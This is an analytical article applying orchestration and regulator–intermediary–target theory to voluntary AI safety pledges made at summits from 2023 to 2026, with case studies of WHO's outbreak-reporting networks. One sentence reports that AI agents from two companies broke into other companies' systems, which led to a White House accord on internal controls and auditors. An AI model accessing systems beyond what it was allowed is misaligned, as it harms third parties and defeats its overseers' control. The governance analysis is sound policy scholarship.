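# Orchestration and regulator–intermediary–target theory applied to AI summit pledges

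## Company pledges at AI summits, 2023 to 2026

An AI summit pledge is a voluntary commitment that AI companies make at a meeting convened by a government, a head of state or a group of states. Most of these pledges concern the safety of the companies' most advanced models. Companies made the first pledge at the White House in July 2023 and had made five more by December 2026: in Seoul, in New Delhi, at the White House again, in Paris, and at a meeting that King Charles III called at Dumfries House in Scotland. Only the Seoul and New Delhi pledges came from the official series of AI summits, which started at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to Time, the series was at first a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI.

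These pledges take an unusual form for an international standard. Governments mostly address such standards to one another or to the national regulators who will apply them to firms. At the AI summits, the firms sign the text themselves, and no named body acts as an intermediary between them and the governments that convened them.

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) describe regulation in terms of three roles. A regulator makes a rule, which may be binding or voluntary. A target is the actor whose behaviour the regulator wants to change. An intermediary works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. For example, a national food agency (the regulator) sets safety rules that a food importer (the target) must meet, and a private auditor (the intermediary) inspects the goods because the agency has too few inspectors. Abbott and colleagues argue that people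 usually picture regulation as a relationship between a regulator and a target, and so overlook the intermediary. Little published work applies their model to AI summits. The companies appear to be targets, but it is harder to say who the regulator is when a company writes part of its own rule, and there appears to be no intermediary.

### Washington and Bletchley, 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven AI companies at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the full fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information with one another, governments and researchers about managing risks. They also agreed to protect their model weights (the numbers that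 make up a trained model) from theft and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. The remaining commitments were to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies chose to start at once, and the fact sheet contains no later dates. The independent experts it mentions test products, but nobody is assigned to check whether the testing took place or whether a company kept the other seven promises. The administration presented the commitments as a first step, with an executive order and legislation to follow, and had already consulted twenty other governments about them.

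Four months later the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its main result was a declaration by 28 countries, and companies played a smaller part. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) mentions four major developers that agreed to open their systems for testing before deployment. This promise was much narrower than the White House one, but the access was to go to a named evaluator, the UK's AI Safety Institute.

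### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The next summit produced the most detailed of the pledges. On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024) lists nine American signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two Korean ones (Samsung Electronics and Naver), and Mistral AI, Cohere, Zhipu.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) records that the list grew on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) names the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

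States signed their own declaration in Seoul. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as parties to this leaders' declaration. China and the United Arab Emirates are not among them, but by approaching companies directly, the two host governments still reached Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Emirates.

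The company pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers only "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. It has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, called outcomes, which cover risk management, the company's internal accountability, and its openness to outsiders.

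The first four paragraphs contain most of the substance. A company first assesses the risks of a model across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It then sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Suppose it sets one threshold at the point where a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It must then monitor how close its models come to that point. It must also explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep the risk within the threshold, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by securing its weights. If a model still reaches the threshold, the company may continue developing or deploying it only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company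 has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last promise drew the most attention, and it is stronger than anything in the 2023 White House commitments. How much it demands depends on where the threshold lies, whether a model has reached it, and whether the safeguards suffice, and the text leaves all three judgements to the company. The company must, however, explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A company may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or a mixture of these, so two signatories can both comply with thresholds that are hard to compare.

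The text provides for outside involvement, but always with a qualification. In assessing risks, companies should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", whether from independent evaluators, home governments or other bodies that those governments favour. They should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", which may include the home government, again as appropriate. They should also share details they cannot publish with these actors. Under the eighth paragraph, companies explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing their risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. A company that involved no outsiders could satisfy this paragraph by saying so.

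A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI's is the United States and Zhipu.ai's is China, although Britain and Korea convened the summit. So the governments that announced the pledge have no special role in carrying it out, except for companies based in their own countries.

Each signatory was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, to show how it met the commitments. This is the only duty in the text with a deadline, and the easiest for outsiders to check, because they only need to see whether the framework was published in time. The contents are harder to check because companies may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly announce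 the change and give reasons.

The signatories also affirmed a list of eight current best practices, which follow the eight White House promises of 2023 almost one for one. The Seoul commitments added the thresholds, the promise to halt and the published framework.

Some people quoted in the UK government's press release expected others to fill gaps in the pledge, though their comments gave no organisation a formal task under it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thought the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them and said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary commitment. The Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, hoped the companies would build cooperative networks with "the AI Safety Institute".

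The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, mainly produced a declaration by states, as the Bletchley summit had. For the Seoul signatories, it mattered chiefly as the deadline for publishing their safety frameworks.

### Four pledges in 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, where states and companies again signed separately. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports that more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles. The Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the company pledge, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) lists four Indian developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, alongside global companies.

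The New Delhi pledge has two parts. Under the first, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", participants will "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on subjects including employment, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second part covers multilingual and contextual evaluations, which test how well models work in different languages and settings, according to PTI's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Companies can choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). Fortune (2026) called both parts safety commitments, but neither obliges a company to limit or halt a model, and they differ considerably from the Seoul commitments.

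The summit also set up no body to follow the matter up. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out that the series has no secretariat, no coordinating body and no framework for tracking progress from one summit to the next. They advocate a larger role for civil society, but the gap they describe is a fact whether or not one agrees with that remedy.

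Company pledges focused on severe risk again in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Under the accord, each company will take four steps. It will adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they act as their designers intend. It will give its oversight staff enough authority to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). It will work with an independent external auditor, who will assess whether the controls work. It will also set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

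Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted the next day that it had no enforcement mechanism. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, add that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures, and that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time". Trump also spoke of a board of about ten people to oversee the enterprise.

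*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six companies agreed on dates with a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord goes further than Seoul in making an outside check a separate step, without the qualifier "as appropriate", though each company hires its own auditor.

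France followed on 9 November with a text that states and companies signed together. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government's version, which has the full list of signatories, is titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training.

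The Paris Call makes a stronger commitment to outside checks in its general language than in its paragraph for developers. All signatories jointly commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. Developers say they will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with existing arrangements. The one body the text names, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is to help make evaluation methods and results comparable between countries and has no mandate to check the companies.

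The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are a borderline case. The King convened AI leaders in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts policy discussions, then led confidential talks on the wording. The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes themes such as prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. It mentions companies whose staff contributed but lists no signatories, and it disclaims any aim of prescribing a regulatory system. The principles belong in this history more because a head of state called companies together than because of anything a company has bound itself to do.

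| Pledge | Convener | Companies | Checking provided for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | President Biden | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Independent experts do part of the product testing | AGORA |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | Indian government | Global frontier companies; Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Soket | No tracking mechanism | IANS; Hickok and colleagues |
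| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | President Trump | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (part of SpaceX) | External auditor and board committee at each company | Rugaber and colleagues |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | French presidency | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; also Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK | Unnamed national authorities and independent evaluators | Dutch government |
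| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | King Charles III | Contributors from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | None announced | Ditchley Foundation |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both White House lists, the Seoul list and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed in Washington in September 2026 but were not on the Paris list six weeks later, and neither was the United States government. Microsoft signed in Paris but had not signed in Washington that September. A company's obligations therefore depend on which meetings it attended and whether it chose to sign there, and no later pledge formally replaces an earlier one.

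### Meetings planned for 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Separately, on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the compact as an agreement among nations, which would make it closer in form to a typical international standard than the pledges companies have signed so far.

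## Orchestration and delegation as ways of governing through a third party

Governors, or actors that try to steer the behaviour of others, often work through a third party. For example, a city hires a company to run its water supply, and aid donors fund local groups to reach people they could not easily reach themselves. Political scientists have usually analysed such arrangements as delegation, in which a governor grants an agent conditional authority and can revoke it. Orchestration theory covers cases where the governor lacks this power and depends on the third party's willingness to help.

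*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines orchestration as enlisting an intermediary "on a voluntary basis in pursuit of a joint governance goal". Two of its four authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, also helped to create the regulator–intermediary–target model. They came to orchestration by studying how international business is regulated. Their paper *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* describes how campaign groups and firms began to build their own regulatory schemes after treaties and intergovernmental organisations had failed to regulate business adequately.

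Governors turn to third parties for similar reasons under delegation and orchestration. The third party may have expertise, closer access to the target, or a better position to monitor it. It can make a policy more acceptable. States, for example, accept help more readily from the World Bank than from a former colonial power. It can also make a promise more believable, as an independent central bank does when the government cannot easily overrule its decisions on inflation. Delegation and orchestration differ in how the governor influences what the third party does.

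### How orchestration works

One of Abbott and colleagues' examples is the World Health Organization (WHO), whose staff have described in detail how they used outbreak-reporting networks. In the 1990s WHO wanted to learn of disease outbreaks early but relied heavily on national governments to report them. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Keller, Blench and colleagues, 2009) lists several reasons why governments report late. For instance, officials fear damage to trade and tourism, and a report may need clearance at several levels of government.

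An orchestrator cannot order anyone to take part, so it starts by looking for a third party that already has roughly the same goal. WHO had two obvious candidates. One was ProMED, a free email service for outbreak news that the Federation of American Scientists founded in 1994, according to *Considerations for an Individual-Level Population Notification System for Pandemic Response*. The other was the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which scans news reports for signs of disease and has human analysts assess what it finds. WHO had helped to create this second intermediary by developing the prototype with Canada in 1997.

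Next, the orchestrator enlists the third party by supporting it. Material support, such as money or staff, increases what the intermediary can do. Ideational support, such as guidance, formal approval or political endorsement, increases its standing with the target. WHO's support for these networks was largely ideational. Grein, Kamara and colleagues (2000) explain in *Rumors of disease in the global village* that in early 1997 WHO set up outbreak verification, a procedure that took in reports from newspapers, email groups and GPHIN as well as from ministries. Under this procedure, a rumour on a mailing list could lead to an official inquiry.

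The orchestrator then steers the intermediary by attaching conditions to its support and by taking the lead in defining the problem. WHO's case fits this step only loosely. Its staff followed up a report if the outbreak had a serious health impact, could cross borders, could disrupt travel or trade, or was likely to need international help. ProMED and GPHIN learned from these criteria what WHO considered important, but they could still publish whatever they liked.

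The last step is to influence the target, here the national health authorities. WHO headquarters passed a report to its regional office, which asked the authorities in the country concerned to confirm the details, usually through WHO's local representative. WHO also offered help, from advice on laboratories to a field team. A ministry that had reported nothing was therefore still asked about a specific outbreak. Between July 1997 and July 1999, WHO circulated reports of 246 outbreaks to about 800 subscribers. Grein and colleagues found that 71% of the initial reports came from unofficial sources. WHO later failed to substantiate only two of the 246 outbreaks.

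WHO also drew these networks and many other institutions into the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which it set up in 1997 and formalised in 2000. GOARN says it now has more than 310 member institutions and networks. A team at WHO headquarters coordinates it, but a steering committee of 21 partner institutions governs it. WHO would have less need to share control with its partners if it could command them.

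Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl call the whole chain the orchestrator–intermediary–target model in *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), the closing chapter of their book on orchestration. The orchestrator can withdraw the support it passes down the chain, but it cannot compel an intermediary that loses interest or disagrees.

### Four modes of governance

The book's opening chapter, *Orchestration* (2015), sorts governance into four modes by combining two dimensions. Governance is direct if the governor deals with the target itself, and indirect if it works through a third party. It is hard if the governor can control the actor it deals with, and soft if it has to rely on persuasion and support.

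| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Hierarchy: a government imposes a binding rule on firms | Collaboration: a government and firms agree on a voluntary standard |
| **Indirect** | Delegation: a city contracts a company to supply water | Orchestration: WHO works with outbreak-reporting networks to influence health ministries |

The line between hard and soft control is blurred. Governments can cancel a contract with an arms manufacturer that delivers late and over budget, but Abbott and colleagues point out that they rarely do, because they would lose money, suffer public embarrassment and perhaps have to buy from a foreign supplier. They try to persuade the manufacturer instead, so what is formally delegation works in practice as orchestration. Governors also combine the modes over time. For example, a government uses hard authority to create an independent central bank, but afterwards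 can only try to persuade it.

Collaboration receives less attention than orchestration in this body of work, but it is the mode that most resembles a meeting between governments and companies. At Seoul in 2024, two governments persuaded companies to sign a text about the companies' own conduct. The governments could not command all of the signatories, and the text did not assign a third party to influence them. By these definitions, the pledge looks like collaboration, though this is an inference because the book appeared eight years before the first pledge.

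The classification matters because an orchestrator can choose its intermediary. WHO could look for organisations that already wanted to publicise outbreaks, and Abbott and colleagues treat this choice as the orchestrator's main protection against an intermediary failing it. A government that collaborates with companies has to deal with the actors whose behaviour it wants to change, whether or not they share its aims, and has no separate body reporting to it on what the companies do. If a third party turns out to be trying to influence the companies with government support, the arrangement moves towards orchestration, and that third party's willingness and ability matter.

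### Unwilling agents and incapable intermediaries

Delegation and orchestration tend to fail in different ways because governors choose their partners differently. A governor that delegates can pick the most capable agent and give less weight to its motives, because it expects a contract to control the agent. The agent then typically fails by not doing a job it could do. From the 1980s, for example, many municipalities hired private firms to run their water services under contracts that covered price, quality and maintenance, but many of the firms persistently underinvested in maintenance. The municipalities' strongest remedy was to take the work back, and a number of them did so in the 1990s and 2000s.

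An orchestrator has to choose partners primarily for their motives, and may end up with one that cannot do the job. Abbott and colleagues' main example is postwar Kosovo, where foreign donors wanted to reconcile the ethnic communities. The groups most willing to help were multi-ethnic and multilingual, and included many women and young intellectuals. These same qualities made them unwelcome in all of the communities. The donors could have made the groups more influential by encouraging them to take sides, but that would have defeated the project's purpose.

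ProMED had a more ordinary problem, a lack of money. In August 2023, 21 of its 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike over what they called a lack of attention and support from its parent body, the International Society for Infectious Diseases (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2023). Weeks earlier, the society had acknowledged a financial crisis and taken steps towards charging ProMED's 20,000 subscribers. In *Statement on the future of ProMED*, MacKinnon, the society's chief executive, wrote that the service needed unrestricted grants and a new business model. Both sides still wanted to track outbreaks, but they disagreed about who was to blame for the shortage of resources.

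An orchestrator can try to make up for such a shortage with support, but the support may be too small or of the wrong kind. Orchestration then becomes what Abbott and colleagues call whitewashing, or "bluewashing" when the United Nations is involved, in which governors and intermediaries appear active but have no effect on the target. The same can happen if a capable intermediary loses interest and makes only symbolic gestures. Meetings and joint statements may continue in either case, so they are poor evidence that orchestration is working. Changes in the target's behavior are better evidence, which for WHO would mean ministries confirming outbreaks and accepting help.

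The two modes also require different kinds of information. Delegation fails if the governor cannot monitor its agent's work. Orchestration gives the governor few ways to correct a bad choice of third party, so it fails if the governor cannot tell in advance which ones really share its goals.

### When governors choose orchestration

Abbott and colleagues expect orchestration mainly where the governor has little capacity to act directly or to enforce a contract. International organisations often fit this description because they have narrow mandates, small budgets and member states watching over them. Weak national governments also fit, since they may be unable to enforce the contracts they sign. Abbott and colleagues see authoritarian governments as an exception, because such governments would often rather give up a goal than loosen their control.

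Governors also orchestrate to get around veto players, the actors whose consent they would need for a formal grant of authority. Delegation attracts attention and often needs prior approval, as when an American president asks the Senate to consent to a treaty. Orchestration can be under way before opponents notice. Some of WHO's member states wanted to remain the only source of official news about outbreaks on their territory. They accepted the new networks because, by the time they became aware of them, the networks had already helped against the respiratory disease SARS.

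*International Organizations as Orchestrators*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, found that states often welcomed orchestration, which complicates this picture of governors bypassing reluctant states. The book's case studies came from trade, finance, labour and other fields. Orchestration gave states some governance without a strong international institution that might later constrain them. When states do not oppose a weak arrangement, they may therefore be content with it rather than unaware of it.

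Both modes work well when many third parties are available, because a governor can replace a poor agent or find an intermediary that is both willing and able. Scarcity harms both modes, but it harms delegation more. A governor with only one possible agent cannot credibly threaten to dismiss it unless the governor can take over the work at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, the governor has to rely on persuasion, and so ends up orchestrating instead of delegating.

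Political motives also affect the choice. Governors who want credit for a policy prefer an agent closely tied to them, while those who want to avoid blame prefer an intermediary they can keep at a distance. Governors may also choose orchestration when an issue matters less to them, because volunteers cost less than paid agents. But volunteers are reluctant to take on work that exposes them to heavy losses, which can favor delegation for such tasks.

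*WHO orchestrates?* (Hanrieder, 2015) compares two areas of WHO's work, disease surveillance and technical assistance to poorer countries, which had both filled with new organisations since the 1980s. In surveillance, WHO remained the focal organisation, the one that others naturally looked to, and the newcomers became its allies. In technical assistance, where it had no such position, its attempts to orchestrate met with growing frustration, and states used contracts for individual projects to tighten their oversight of it. Having many third parties available is therefore of limited use to a governor if they have little reason to follow it.

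Most of these conditions explain why a governor would orchestrate instead of delegating, but they are much less useful for explaining why it would act without a third party. Britain and South Korea had no authority over most of the companies that signed at Seoul. That kind of weakness should favour orchestration, yet the two governments approached the companies directly.

### The Governor's Dilemma

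*Competence versus control*, a later article by Abbott and colleagues, argues that the choice between modes reflects a deeper problem, the governor's dilemma. A competent intermediary has expertise, credibility or operational capacity that the governor needs. The governor would suffer if the intermediary withheld these or used them against it, so the intermediary has leverage and is difficult to control. Tight control limits what the intermediary can do, so the governor loses some of the competence it sought.

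Theories of delegation usually attribute the governor's difficulty to agents knowing more than their principals and being able to hide what they do. The competence–control dilemma concerns power, so better monitoring would not remove it. A governor might see exactly what an indispensable intermediary is doing and still be unable to stop it. Rittberger (2024), in *The competence–control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, has since applied the idea to the bodies that help regulate the EU's common market.

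Support can make the dilemma worse over time. After the EU created its single market in 1992, several governments helped domestic banks merge and expand abroad to protect them from foreign takeovers. The banks grew, depended less on their home markets and became less loyal to the governments that had helped them. In the early 2010s, many large banks lobbied for European supervision to replace national supervision.

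GPHIN's later history shows both sides of the dilemma. It was WHO's main system for monitoring the media, according to *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance*, but it belonged to Canada's public health agency. It had typically sent 21 to 90 alerts a year, but in 2019 it sent one, according to The Tyee's *Why Canada So Late To Meet Pandemic Risk* (2021). Approval of alerts had moved from lower-level staff to senior managers. The Canadian government said it made this change so that senior officials would know which alerts were going out (openparliament.ca, 2020).

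This looks like a case of closer control making an intermediary less useful, though the evidence is incomplete. An independent review panel concluded that someone had directed a pause in the alerts, but found no documents showing who had asked for the changes or why. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* stresses that GPHIN never shut down and warned Canadian officials about COVID-19. GPHIN detected the outbreak in Wuhan on 30 December 2019 and reported it within Canada the next day, but it issued no formal alert. According to the panel's interim report, as quoted by CJME, foreign subscribers received only alerts, so some of them had no early signal from GPHIN.

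WHO could not order GPHIN to resume its alerts, but it was less dependent on them because ProMED picked up the same outbreak from two articles that Chinese media published on 30 December. Using several intermediaries reduces the leverage each one has over a governor, though it does not give the governor control over any of them.

### Orchestration compared with no governance

Abbott and colleagues concede that orchestration is often weak. But they argue that unless delegation is a realistic option, "the correct counterfactual for assessing orchestration is the absence of governance". By that standard, even fairly ineffective orchestration may be the best arrangement available. They propose this comparison but do not test it. WHO's networks allow a rough test because their staff recorded what did and did not come from official channels.

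The figures on coverage support the defence. In every region of the world, unofficial sources supplied most of the first reports that WHO circulated from 1997 to 1999. They did so even for cholera, plague and yellow fever, which came under international health rules. For a slightly later period, Keller and colleagues report that GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of 578 outbreaks that WHO verified. These shares probably overstate the networks' contribution, since WHO would eventually have learned of some of the outbreaks through official channels.

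The evidence on speed is weaker. For outbreaks with a known start date, Grein and colleagues found a median delay of 18 days before WHO received its first report, and the delay was similar for official and unofficial sources. The networks seem to have alerted WHO to more outbreaks, but not sooner. Grein and colleagues, who worked at WHO, also acknowledged that nobody had measured how much the information improved countries' preparedness or response.

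The system's best-known success is detecting SARS, but its value as an early warning in that case is doubtful. Keller and colleagues, some of whom worked on GPHIN, write that it detected an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong, in southern China, on 27 November 2002. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004) describes the same signal as media reports of influenza. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 and 11 December, and was told on 12 December that tests had found ordinary influenza, at a normal level for the season. Investigators later concluded that Guangdong had probably had simultaneous outbreaks of influenza and the first wave of SARS. Although the orchestrated system had worked as designed, WHO had learned nothing about the new disease.

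China officially reported the outbreak on 11 February 2003, almost eleven weeks after the first signal in November. The city of Guangzhou told the press the same day, and an email about deaths in Guangdong had reached WHO's Beijing office the day before. These events make it hard to attribute much of the official report to the November signal.

The networks made a clearer difference to the response. Teams from the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network were already collecting information about patients in Vietnam and Hong Kong before WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March. After a second alert three days later, the network linked laboratory scientists, doctors and epidemiologists electronically, and they quickly shared what they learned about the disease's cause and spread. WHO used the results to advise hospitals and travellers, and declared the outbreak contained on 5 July. Orchestration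 did well here compared with no international response. Heymann and Rodier were senior WHO officials with an interest in the system's reputation, but WHO could hardly have assembled so many laboratories and field teams from its own staff.

This defence holds only where a stronger arrangement is unrealistic, which depends partly on what governors choose to do and can change. In May 2003 the health ministers of WHO's 192 member states endorsed the way the network had gathered information about SARS. When WHO rewrote its International Health Regulations, it included intelligence from open sources for the first time, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. States had resisted this in the 1990s, but within a decade it was part of a formal agreement, partly because orchestration had succeeded.

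Orchestration could also have the opposite effect. If a weak arrangement persuades legislators or the public that someone is dealing with a problem, it may delay a stronger one, and the result could be worse than no arrangement. Abbott and colleagues' account of whitewashing points to this risk, but their comparison with no governance leaves it out. A fair assessment would therefore also have to consider which measures the arrangement made more or less likely.

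The same reasoning applies to collaboration with AI companies, but the answer depends on the signatory. Britain and South Korea could not have legislated for how Zhipu.ai develops its models in China, so the realistic alternative to its Seoul pledge may well have been nothing. South Korea did have authority over Samsung and Naver, as the United States did over the seven companies that came to the White House in 2023. A binding rule was at least legally possible for those companies, so comparing their pledges only with no governance may make the pledges look better than they were.

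## The regulator–intermediary–target model

The regulator–intermediary–target (RIT) model examines both how a governor gets a third party to act and what the third party then does to the target. Theories of orchestration and delegation concentrate on the first question. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal set out the model in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), the opening article of a journal issue in which other researchers applied it to food safety, fisheries, labour standards and human rights.

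The model generalises both orchestration and delegation because Abbott and colleagues set no condition on how the regulator obtains help. The regulator may sign a contract, grant legal authority, offer support, or make no arrangement at all. They also think that delegation theorists focus too little on how the intermediary affects the target. An auditor might follow every instruction from a food agency and still fail to change how a farm handles its produce.

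The regulator can be a private organisation as well as a government agency. The Marine Stewardship Council, for example, sets standards for sustainable fishing that fisheries adopt voluntarily, and independent auditors certify the ones that comply.

### What an intermediary is and what it contributes

An intermediary is any actor that works with a regulator, even indirectly, to influence a target. Intermediaries can be campaign groups, public bodies, companies such as credit rating agencies, or even states, as when one state encourages others to comply with a UN Security Council mandate. The definition excludes brokers, matchmakers and other go-betweens where no regulation is involved.

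The definition of an intermediary does not depend on its motives. An auditing firm may work only for its fee, while a campaign group may want companies to do more than the rule requires. This differs greatly from orchestration, where the intermediary has to share the governor's goal to some extent.

Abbott and colleagues group the capacities a regulator may seek in an intermediary into four types. Operational capacity is the ability to do practical work, such as inspecting sites, advising companies or delivering services. It includes access to the target, which an intermediary sometimes has when the regulator does not. Expertise covers knowledge of the rules, how the target's business works, and local conditions.

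A monitor needs independence from the target for its findings to be credible, while someone who assesses whether the regulator's rules work needs independence from the regulator. Independence is a matter of degree, since an auditor may be formally independent of a company and still rely on it for income. Legitimacy, the remaining capacity, means that the people concerned accept the intermediary as the right body for the job. They may accept it because it is expert and independent, or because it consults more widely than the regulator.

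An intermediary can have these capacities in one setting and lack them in another. These capacities can also vary within one organisation, as *Rethinking capacities of regulatory market-assurance intermediaries* (Auld and Renckens, 2025) found in a study of the 283 individuals who carried out 312 audits for the MSC. The study found biases in the assessors' backgrounds, the make-up of their teams and their experience of such audits that a study of the auditing firms alone would miss. The MSC only partly controlled these matters. A regulator that approves an auditing firm therefore has not settled how expert or independent the individual auditors will be.

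Sometimes no suitable intermediary exists, and the regulator has to create one. The UN Environment Programme, for instance, helped create the Global Reporting Initiative, an organisation with members from several sectors that adopts and implements voluntary standards.

### The five stages of regulation

Abbott and Snidal had earlier divided regulation into five stages: agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. The 2017 article focuses on the last three, which take place after a rule is adopted. It discusses agenda-setting and negotiation mainly to explain how intermediaries influence later revisions to the rule.

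People decide which problems need a rule at the agenda-setting stage, and settle the rule's content at the negotiation stage. Organisations that later become intermediaries often lobby at both stages, and regulators may ask for their expertise. *The European regulation of corporate social responsibility* examines how groups acting for beneficiaries influenced European rules on companies' social responsibilities between 2000 and 2017. It finds that campaign groups, investors and trade unions had a key role in reshaping the rules once their interests converged.

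During implementation, an intermediary turns a general rule into instructions that a particular company can follow. It may write a guide, train staff, or compare the costs of different ways to comply. Abbott and colleagues expect regulators to use intermediaries for this more often when a rule is broad or ambiguous or applies to very different targets.

Evidence from Indonesian cocoa farming suggests that the choice of intermediary matters at this stage. *The role of intermediaries in the implementation of sustainability standards* compares three companies that buy cocoa and organise certification for groups of farmers under the Rainforest Alliance standard, using sources including 43 interviews and a survey of 228 certified farmers. Each company engaged other intermediaries for parts of the work, and differences in how these arrangements were structured and in the capacities of those involved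 affected how well the companies implemented the standard. Three companies in one sector are a small sample, but because all three applied the same standard, the standard alone cannot explain the differences in implementation.

An intermediary can monitor a target through routine inspections, which political scientists call "police patrols", or by responding when someone reports a problem, which they call "fire alarms". Both require access, expertise and enough independence for others to believe the findings. Funding is a difficulty with both. If the target pays, outsiders may doubt the results, and if the regulator pays, it gains a means of controlling the intermediary.

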